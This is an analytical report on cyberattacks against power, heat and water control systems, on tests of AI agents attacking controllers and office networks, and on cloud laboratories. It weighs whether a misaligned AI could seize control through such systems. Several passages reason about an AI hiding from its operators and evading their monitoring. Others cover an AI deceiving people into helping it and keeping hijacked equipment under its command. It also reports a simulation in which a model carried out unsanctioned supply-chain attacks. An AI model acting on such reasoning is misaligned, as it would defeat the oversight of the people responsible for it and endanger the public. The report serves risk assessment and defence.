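Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation outside Kyiv stopped carrying power, and part of the city lost electricity. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* says the attackers had probably entered the office network of the grid company, Ukrenergo, early that year. They began collecting passwords on 1 December and reached the substation's controls through a computer connected to both the office and industrial networks.

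Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to the security researcher Joe Slowik (2018). C4ISRNET's *Hackers’ methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack* reports that the power was back by 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes after it failed.

The outage was short, but the attackers had needed very little labour to trigger it. In the 2015 attack, 20 people had spent 45 minutes operating the utilities' software themselves. Lee and Conway say the 2016 malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride, could do the equivalent in 45 seconds, and that the attackers could have used it at any transmission substation with the same equipment. But the malware saved time only at the last step. The attackers had still spent most of a year reaching it, during which Ukrenergo had many chances to notice them. The Idaho researchers matched the attack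 to 31 known techniques and found that 29 came before the blackout.

The attackers also tried and failed to disable the substation's protective relays. Dragos thinks the blackout was only preparation, and that the operation's main purpose was to leave the transmission equipment unprotected so that the attackers could damage it. If they had succeeded, Ukrenergo might have had to replace equipment as well as close breakers.

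In 2017, attackers targeted a safety instrumented system at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia with malware known as Triton or Trisis. An error in the malware put the system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down. According to Cary and Cebul, the shutdown was short and did no lasting damage. Without the error, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage.

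Lee and Conway describe Triton as the first malware to target safety systems directly "with lethal intent". They are inferring that intent, since the attack never reached its last stage. A plant can run without its safety system, so disabling it does harm only if something else goes wrong or somebody makes it go wrong. This makes their reading plausible, but an attacker who only wanted to halt production might also target the safety system, because it can shut the plant down.

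Triton's error did little harm because engineers design safety systems to stop the process when in doubt. In 2014, a spying program called Havex was also reportedly exposed when it set off an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. Designing safety systems this way makes many industrial sites much easier to stop than to destroy. But when a site supplies electricity or water, stopping it is enough to hurt the public. Langner adds that safety systems have backup components and check their own programs, but that designers meant these features to guard against breakdowns, not cyberattacks.

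### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to sabotage at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer. The main sources are two reports by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams: the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which covers the smaller of the two combined heat and power plants.

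At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that connected each site to the regional grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or command the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers' access also put generation at risk. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable.

The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been exploring its network on and off since March, particularly its industrial systems. On the day of the attack, they launched a program to destroy the data on the plant's computers. Security software detected the program tampering with decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines.

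At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers reached the machinery. At about 7 a.m. they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began the recovery about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

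CERT Polska found that the attackers had spent about a week studying the plant's network, including on Christmas Day, and had automated part of the final attack. Their attempts to connect to one make of motor drive still failed, most likely because they had not finished their reconnaissance. The plant's owner mistook the attack for an error by one of the contractors doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks that day.

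### New ways in

The attackers reached the smaller plant from a wind farm. Both sites had devices on a private cellular network, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with the equipment it supervised. Any device on the network could connect to any other, and the plant's device still had its factory password. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had entered a plant through such a network. It surveyed other organizations, found the same configuration to be common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad.

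This route exists because electricity now comes from many more places. Large power stations have staff on site. Wind farms, solar farms and grid batteries are smaller and more scattered, and the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the Polish grid are usually unstaffed. The grid operator supervises these substations remotely, and maintenance companies log in for repairs. According to CERT Polska, installers often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites. Even a farm that matters very little to the national supply may give an intruder a way into a more important site.

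Polish grid operators typically require commands to travel over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the operator's own network. The installer had followed this rule at the wind farm the attackers used, but the rule did not cover the cellular router's administrative settings, and the attackers got in through those.

Other industries have made similar changes. IBM's *Do you show up on Shodan* lists vendor support platforms, building-management systems and cloud-connected devices among the reasons once-isolated equipment is now visible from outside. These connections differ in how much access they give. A cloud service that only collects readings lets outsiders observe a plant but not control it, while one that lets the vendor install updates gives them some control as well.

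### Counting exposed controllers

The security company Censys regularly scans the internet for industrial equipment that responds to connections. Its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 such hosts worldwide in early 2026, around 4 percent more than in 2024. The United States had more than 40,000 of them. A rival firm's survey, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), describes its own counts as flat. Years of official warnings have therefore not produced a clear fall, although Europe's share of the Censys total fell from 36.5 to 32 percent.

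About 70 percent of the hosts in the Censys data are on consumer and mobile networks. Many of them control pumps, wells and substations in places where a cellular connection may be the only option. Public records for their IP addresses tend to list the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller may have no way to warn its owner.

A host is an internet address, and the number of hosts can be quite different from the number of plants. After attackers locked US water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026, security companies published several counts of exposed equipment from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation. Censys found 2,945 hosts in the United States, down from 3,891 in April, while Flare found 1,610. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, examined why the counts differed so much and concluded that none was wrong.

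The total from the scans is too high, partly because one site may have several addresses. When Cheek grouped neighbouring addresses in a sample of 434 hosts, he found about 285 installations. Some hosts are also decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. At least 42 "controllers" were running on rented cloud servers, all with the same made-up serial number. More than a third of the hosts in the Censys data were cellular modems with the controller connected behind them. These still belong in an estimate of reach, since a command can pass through the modem.

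Other factors make the total too low. Many connections are intermittent, so Cheek found 1,512 US controllers at one point in time but 2,810 over a month. Some older models use a protocol that the main scans do not cover. Cheek estimates with moderate confidence that between 1,600 and 2,100 US sites with Rockwell equipment are reachable at any given moment.

None of these scans can detect equipment on a private cellular network. CERT Polska checked whether the device at the smaller heat and power plant had ever been exposed to the public internet and ruled it out, so an exposure survey would have missed the entry point for the most physically disruptive of the Polish attacks. The scans also cannot show what a controller does or whether an outsider could change its settings, so a count of 134,000 hosts might include a city's main pumping station along with many devices of little importance.

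### Why the damage has stayed small

A takeover that relied on wrecking infrastructure would have to disrupt whole countries for long enough to defeat any organized response. The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit three electricity utilities, which restored power in about six hours, according to Lee and Conway. The 2016 attack cut off part of Kyiv for 72 minutes, and the shutdowns in Saudi Arabia and Poland were short and confined to one plant each. Even Stuxnet only delayed one programme. Perhaps industrial systems are hard to break, or few people with the necessary skill have tried to do serious damage.

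Stuxnet is the best evidence of restraint by attackers. Langner calculates that its makers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for every controller they infected by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Instead, they wrote code that monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before it destroyed them, so that the rotors would wear out early. The second version left the protection system running, although its makers already had the code to interfere with that system. Langner argues that mass destruction would have exposed the sabotage and, because Iran had so many spares in storage, would not have delayed it any longer than gradual damage. He is inferring motives from code, but the inference is strong because the attackers did extra work to limit the damage.

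Restraint explains much less about the other three cases. In Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, the attackers seem to have wanted to do more harm but made technical mistakes. CERT Polska compares the Polish attacks to arson. The harm there was limited by security software, saved copies of the controllers' programs, quick-thinking staff, and the wind and solar farms' small share of the national supply. The attacks on the farms are harder to interpret, since the attackers cut communications but did not interfere with generation. They may have held back or may not have known how to do anything worse.

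Attackers' mistakes are poor protection, because the next group can correct them. Differences between plants protect better, but they may be shrinking. Lee and Conway are especially worried about Pipedream, a set of attack tools that US agencies and Dragos identified before anyone had used it. Earlier tools were largely specific to one site, whereas Pipedream uses software common to many industries and, in their view, could work almost anywhere. Dragos has a commercial interest in such warnings, and nobody has reported Pipedream doing physical damage. But Langner had already made a similar argument in 2013. Power stations and substations resemble one another far more than uranium plants do, so an attacker who could tolerate some failures might give up precision and attack many of them at once.

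The public record is also incomplete. Lee and Conway know of companies that cannot tell whether an attack caused a breakdown, because they did not keep the network data that would show it. The Polish plant nearly became another case. There have probably been more small attacks than anyone has counted, but an attack that blacked out a country for weeks would be very hard to miss.

Spare parts, backups and experienced staff have been the most dependable protection so far. The staff of one Polish plant could restore a few controllers themselves, but none of these attacks showed what would happen if thousands of sites failed at once.

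Governments have reasons for restraint that a misaligned AI might not share. A state that attacks another's power grid risks retaliation and reveals access it might have preferred to save for a war. An AI that expected people to shut it down would also have reason to stay hidden, but only until it was ready to act openly.

Acting openly also makes it harder for an attacker to stay in control. In Poland, the attackers broke the farms' controllers so thoroughly that nobody, including the attackers, could command them remotely. To cover their tracks, they also wrecked the device they had used to enter the smaller plant. Stuxnet kept control of equipment at Natanz for longer because its effects looked like ordinary breakdowns. But its makers did not fully control it either. They had built no way to switch it off inside an infected controller, and it kept running after Iran blocked its communications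 in August 2010. An AI that wanted to rule through industrial controls would have to keep them working and under its command after the operators had noticed, and the operators could still go to the site and disconnect them.

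## What AI adds to attacks on industrial systems

The attackers who failed to connect to one make of motor drive at a Polish heat and power plant probably needed more time, or someone who knew the equipment. AI models can now save attackers some of that time and provide some of that expertise, because they can read manuals, write code for unfamiliar devices and interpret their readings.

Of the five conditions of reach, AI contributes most directly to legibility, because it makes a plant's existing data and documents useful to people who could not have understood them before. It can also help with access and authority, by finding exposed equipment and stealing logins. It adds nothing to actuation, since the plant's own motors and valves carry out the physical actions. There is little evidence yet on whether AI would help an effect persist once operators respond.

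### Specialist knowledge as a barrier

Attackers once might have had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before they could target it. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), industrial security specialists say AI has reduced the time and expertise this takes but has not fundamentally changed how attackers break in.

Information about how a controller communicates is often public and is the same for every unit of a given model. It is harder to find out what each setting does at a particular plant, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle. An outsider can learn it only from the plant's own records or by changing something and watching what happens.

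The article also reports that industrial firms are asking public AI models for help with engineering problems, and that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit eventually from the knowledge that builds up there. That would depend on whether AI companies train their models on these conversations. But an AI agent may not need a plant's secrets in advance if it can work them out by experimenting.

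### From a reachable controller to a physical effect

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do that. They connected commercial controllers from four manufacturers to computer simulations of four industrial processes, including a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. Each agent received a controller's network address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal, such as overheating the vessel. The researchers did not tell it which protocol the controller used or which of its stored values affected the pumps and heaters.

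The agent had an hour and 100 actions. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds while the controller's own program counteracted the attack. The result was based on a separate recording of the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success. Five models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. Of the 240 attempts, 75 succeeded.

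| Model | Successful attempts (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 produced half of the successes, usually within about 40 actions. The other models' scores may understate their ability because refusals counted as failures.

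Most failures came at one of two points. In 98 attempts, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. Nearly all of these involved one of two controllers whose protocols the agents struggled to use. In another 62 attempts, the agent changed a value that mattered to the process but could not keep the process in the harmful state.

Two further experiments suggest that neither obstacle is permanent. When the researchers ran all four processes through one shared protocol on a software controller, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 attempts, and half of the attempts succeeded. In the other experiment, the researchers gave agents more detailed readings from the process, and the success rate among attempts that changed a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 percent. This is unusually direct evidence that making a process easier to understand extends an agent's reach, since the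 agents had the same access to the controllers in both cases.

The results also weaken Cary and Cebul's argument that differences between plants protect them, because GPT 5.5 did part of the engineering work for each controller and process in the test without equipment-specific instructions. But a tank with a few pumps is much simpler than a refinery, so the test does not show how the work would grow with the size of the plant.

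Zhou and colleagues also left out most of what limited the damage in earlier attacks. They gave the agents a network connection to the controllers and set the controllers up to accept changes. No operators were watching, and the tests included no independent safety equipment or machinery that could break. A thirty-second test can show that an agent can overcome a control program, but not whether the effect would last after a technician reset the controller.

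### Attack plans and a contest

The security company Frenos tested an earlier stage of an attack. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a given objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that 2,520 of the study's nearly 17,000 tests were attempts at complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts, while three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent.

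The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run, succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for the best American one. Oddly, this free model also beat three frontier models. The frontier models may have been worse at planning or may have refused more often, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name any of the models.

Frenos scored plans that nobody carried out, and a plan that looks complete can still fail at the first device that behaves differently from its manual. Frenos also sells security testing for industrial systems, so it benefits if utilities are worried. However, its researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

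An AI system also did well in a 2025 contest run by Dragos. The 48-hour event drew more than 1,000 teams, who analysed malware, network recordings and computer logs from industrial settings. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that their system briefly took first place after seven hours and solved 32 of the 34 challenges. It finished sixth, although they stopped it halfway through. The top three teams, all human, solved 33.

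The researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the system. People had to fetch the challenges for it, submit its answers and give it a few hints, and it lost points for using every official hint available. Most of the tasks resembled an investigation after an attack, so the result is better evidence that AI can interpret industrial data than that it can break into a plant. The same skill would help an attacker who had just copied a utility's files.

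### Adapting an attack to a new device

Researchers at the security company Forescout tested AI on a harder technical job, adapting a working attack they already had on one model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to a related model. In the test, reported in September 2026, they used Anthropic's Claude. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which crashed the second controller but could not take it over. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with the researchers' help. The job took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

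The researchers had to steer Claude away from several dead ends and tell it what to concentrate on. When it then tried to improve the attack, it permanently disabled the controller. That might not matter to an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump, but one that wanted to keep controlling the pump would no longer be able to.

Forescout concludes that this kind of attack is less attractive than easier alternatives for now because of the cost, difficulty and expertise it requires. That seems right while so many exposed controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect. Cheaper exploits would matter more if owners secured those controllers.

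### Getting to the controls

PLCBench left out the step of getting through a utility's office network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes that step in one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit.

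At first, no model completed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower". According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computer systems before reaching the control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in three of ten attempts. In the same round of testing, it completed the longer corporate attack in six of ten.

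These ranges had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the agents started with a foothold in the network. Tests on them cannot show whether an agent would have avoided security software like that which stopped a destructive program at one of the Polish plants. But many small utilities lack the staff and budget to watch their networks closely, so an undefended range is somewhat realistic for them.

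### What attackers did in 2026

The clearest public record of AI in an attack on a utility comes from Monterrey, Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into the water and drainage utility in January 2026 as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organizations. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* covers the investigation by Dragos. Investigators examined about 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had generated, so they did not have to infer AI's role from the speed or style of the attack.

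According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for reconnaissance, writing tools, attacking passwords and moving between computers that were already compromised. The attacker did this work in the office network to find a way to the industrial systems. Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized" knowledge of industrial systems. The Monterrey evidence supports the narrower claim that AI can help an attacker recognize industrial systems and look for a route to them, though damaging equipment such as a pump would still require knowledge of that equipment.

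On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against controllers made by Siemens. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) states as observed fact that the attackers were using AI to write scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change the controllers' data. The agencies assess that the attackers were "likely" gathering information and preparing for later disruption. They do not name the attackers, and they list equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences. The main text does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts.

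In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, said that this preparation was the first half of an operation and that the second half would be easy. PLCBench is a rough test of this claim. GPT 5.5 reached its goal in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it had changed a value that affected the process. The other four models together did so in 37 of 97 such attempts. Proctor may therefore be right about attackers who use the strongest models on simple, unguarded equipment, but the second half was still difficult for most of the models.

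The attacks on US water systems did more harm. Utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that authorities linked to Iran. The attackers changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. Sabin reports changes in water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices in some towns.

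It is unclear how much AI contributed to the water attacks. The August advisory came out while officials were still dealing with them, and it covers a type of device the attackers targeted. But the agencies do not say that AI-generated scripts caused the disruption. Help Net Security describes a suspected Iranian campaign, going back to at least March, against controllers in water, energy and government facilities. The campaign did not need to exploit a software flaw, and people could have carried it out without AI, even if AI helped them do it faster or at more sites.

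Even less is known about a four-day shutdown at a British power plant around the same time. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken in, and that the incident did not affect the wider electricity supply. If the report is right, the plant was down for longer than the Ukrainian utilities in 2015 or the Polish plant in 2025. According to Sabin's article, the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. It is also unclear whether the intruders stopped the plant or the owner shut it down as a precaution. Markus Mueller, of the security firm Nozomi Networks, has "medium confidence" that the same group carried out the British and American attacks, but that would not show that the group used AI in Britain.

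### Automated campaigns

By the autumn, attackers were giving AI more of the work. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It did not identify any victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure organizations.

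The FBI's warning is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source tool intended for authorized security testing. The tool came out in July, and the FBI said in an earlier alert, on 13 November, that it had been abused since at least August. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX automates the stages from reconnaissance to data theft, but people still choose the targets and supervise. "Critical infrastructure" in such a warning can mean a power company's email or its generators, and stealing data does not operate any machinery.

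ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool once people have copied it. The software-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A survey of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, the figures support Dubber and Lazar's claim, part of their argument about military cyber agents, that nobody can recall software from every machine that has a copy.

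### What human attackers reveal about misaligned AI

People wanted these attacks, chose the targets and obtained the computers and AI models they needed. A model that writes a malicious script on request shows that it can write one, but not that it would attack a waterworks to pursue a goal of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for AI to undermine human control: capability, opportunity and propensity. The campaigns provide evidence about capability and some about opportunity, since an AI could reach the same exposed controllers, but almost none about propensity.

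A misaligned AI would also have to do things that human attackers now do for it. It would need somewhere to run, and it would have to hide its activity from the company that operates it, which may be monitoring its output. When it got stuck, it could not count on the kind of help that the Forescout researchers gave Claude, unless it deceived someone into helping.

In other ways, an AI might have an easier time than these attackers. They had to use models that sometimes refused, or open models that were usually weaker, while a misaligned frontier model would not need to get past its own safeguards. It might also already have a legitimate login. Thapa and colleagues treat this as a separate risk. Attackers using AI increase the threat from outside, while an AI system that an operator has installed may have authority over equipment and pursue objectives that differ from the operator's. Tests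 of how well AI can break into systems are of little use for assessing an AI that already has access.

Tests in which an AI does something its instructions did not permit give more direct evidence of propensity than the Siemens campaign does. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than the company's earlier models did. Behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a real network, though.

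### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, this took far less time than it would have without Claude. A utility could use such exercises to decide which equipment to protect first.

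Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Before the Dragos contest, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used their AI system to examine products from the heat pump maker Ecoforest and found that an outsider could change heating settings remotely. They told the company and Spain's national cybersecurity institute in June 2025. More than 120 days later the weaknesses were still there, although fixing them required only settings changes and no downtime.

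Many industrial repairs are harder than that one. A utility may have to interrupt an essential service to test or install an update, and some equipment reacts badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a security test can cause an outage. AI can search for flaws continuously, but someone has to schedule the shutdown and visit the pumping station to fix them. Lee and Conway's finding that most patches for industrial equipment do not remove the risk makes this imbalance worse.

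In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, the chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, argues that owners should focus on removing attackers' path to the equipment more than on getting better at detecting AI attacks. The August advisory also recommends taking controllers off the internet, and it warns that some owners don't know theirs are exposed because a contractor set up the connection. Removing that connection would work equally well against a person, a script or a misaligned AI, so owners would not need to know which one was attacking.

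For equipment that has to stay connected, PLCBench also suggests limiting which values a remote session may change and granting access to detailed readings separately from permission to change settings. Zhou and colleagues did not test these defences. The FBI wants organizations to contain intrusions automatically and to require human approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Automatic containment makes sense when an attack moves faster than staff can respond, but at a waterworks it could cut off a control that operators need.

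Money and staff are the more immediate shortage. During the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. The federal government has since cut some of its cybersecurity resources. Shortly after the water attacks, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which brings in private-sector specialists to help water utilities secure their industrial equipment. AI companies and security organizations have also started their own programmes.

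## Remotely operated laboratories

A remotely operated laboratory might give an AI an ability it did not have before, such as a way to make a new material, whereas an intruder who takes over a waterworks can misuse only the equipment already there. The AI might not need to break in, because some laboratories run experiments for customers who send their instructions over the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI takeover depends on some such arrangement, since somebody has to make and test the AI's first biological designs.

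A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers order experiments remotely through software. Transcriptic, a Silicon Valley start-up founded in 2012, called itself the first in the life sciences, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also plans the experiments and decides what to try next, though some people use the two terms interchangeably.

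### From an order to an experiment

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how an order proceeds. The customer opens an account and sets out the experiment in the provider's software, which turns the plan into code for the machines. The materials may come from the customer, another company or the laboratory's own stock. Once the robots start, many laboratories send back readings in near real time, and the customer can often change the instructions during the experiment.

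Customers share the instruments, so software also has to schedule the work. Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, advertises more than 150 instruments in *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation* and says it adds another of the same type when use passes 70 percent. The Guardian reports that at Strateos, formerly Transcriptic, magnetic conveyor belts carry samples to the right workstation and robot arms load them.

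| Step | What software and robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Record the customer's name, affiliation and payment details | Discuss the customer's aims and approve the work |
| Writing the protocol | Turn the plan into machine instructions | Adapt it to the laboratory's instruments |
| Supplying materials | Keep track of stock | Ship, prepare and load samples and chemicals |
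| Running the experiment | Schedule it, move samples, mix and heat them | Repair instruments |
| Measuring and reporting | Take readings and upload the data | Look into results that make no sense |
| Returning products | Record what the experiment made | Unload the samples and, if the customer wants them, ship them |

Grad students can do some of the repair work remotely, but someone has to be in the laboratory to refill an empty bottle. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

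### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

In a study announced in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a cloud laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, collect the molecular machinery inside, and mix it with DNA and a long list of chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict.

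Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times, alongside control samples. Robots dispensed the ingredients and kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours but sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The test protein glows green, so a machine measured each well's brightness to determine how much protein it contained. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

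OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give those totals for the whole project, but count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds. The rounds took six months, and the last three took two months.

The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous best of $698, which another research group had published in 2025. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff filled by hand, because the other group had also used tubes. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen probably reaches the mixture, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein. Another recipe cost slightly more and did much better in the plates, although its results there varied widely.

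| Recipe | Cost per gram (tubes) | Protein per litre (tubes) | Protein per litre (robots' plates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | $698 | 2.39 g | About 0.25 g |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 g | 0.29 g |
| Best all-round new recipe | $430 | 3.04 g | 0.72 g |

Before the robots ran a design, a program checked it and rejected plates with the wrong layout, missing controls, ingredients that were not in stock, or volumes outside the permitted range. GPT-5 had to write twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed. Of the 480 plates that the robots ran, two had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed amount of a required ingredient to make room for others, which made the total volume too large. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well.

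The program checked whether an experiment was properly specified and whether the robots could carry it out, but not whether it was dangerous. GPT-5 was limited to harmless work because it could choose only the amounts of ingredients on a short list that people had written.

Smith and colleagues describe people doing a good deal more than preparing, loading and unloading supplies, though they say those tasks made up most of the human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that operated the robots. They grew the bacteria, prepared the extract, assembled the DNA and paid an outside company to produce it in bulk. When GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, staff changed several of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Staff bought the ones they could find, but most of the enzymes on its list were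 not for sale.

These contributions make it hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after staff had improved the extract and the DNA, and after GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis software and the other group's paper. These changes came at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The task suited robots unusually well because a machine could read the result, a single number, the next day. The experiments used one protein and one kind of bacterial extract. When the researchers tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test, although a different test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the improvement carries over to other proteins and systems, and that the work still needed experienced operators.

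### Other AI-run laboratories in 2026

Researchers gave GPT-5 its goal, but an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden helped choose what to investigate. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. With minimal human intervention, the system identified questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. This extends the range of scientific decisions AI can make, but yeast is among the easiest organisms to keep and study.

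Other researchers have worked on automating the troubleshooting that Ginkgo's staff did themselves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes AI agents that use a simulation to catch errors before the robots start, and that can resume an experiment without wasting materials after a machine stops. The agents also designed tests to find the causes of slightly inaccurate measurements, such as a liquid that had settled into layers. The robot agent in *LabEvolver* (2026) responds to the actual state of the laboratory and learns from its earlier attempts. If such methods become reliable, a laboratory will need fewer experienced people, but the methods will not solve supply problems, such as when nobody sells the right enzyme.

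Claims about this kind of work need checking. A-Lab, an earlier robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, became known for its novel compounds, but in January 2026 its researchers published a correction revising their claims about what was new and what the robots had made. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and machine learning can work together, not as a count of discoveries. It also notes that a laboratory may be well connected but able to do only a few things, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent.

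### How many laboratories an AI could use

RAND's April 2025 survey, *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*, identified 15 cloud laboratory organizations worldwide. Brockmann and colleagues write that the first ones appeared in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore.

Few cloud labs would take an order from a stranger. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of RAND's 15 are private companies' internal platforms. That leaves a handful that sell to outside scientists, mainly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each company has its own software for specifying experiments, and its staff have to help new customers get a procedure working, so they have many chances to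 ask what the procedure is for.

The post responds well to the worry that a terrorist could order a pathogen with a credit card, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned AI. A company that connects an AI agent to its own robots gives the agent access and some authority without any sales conversation. An agreement between two companies gave GPT-5 access to its laboratory. A count of the platforms a misaligned AI could reach should therefore include internal ones, which makes RAND's count of 15 a better starting point than the handful open to customers.

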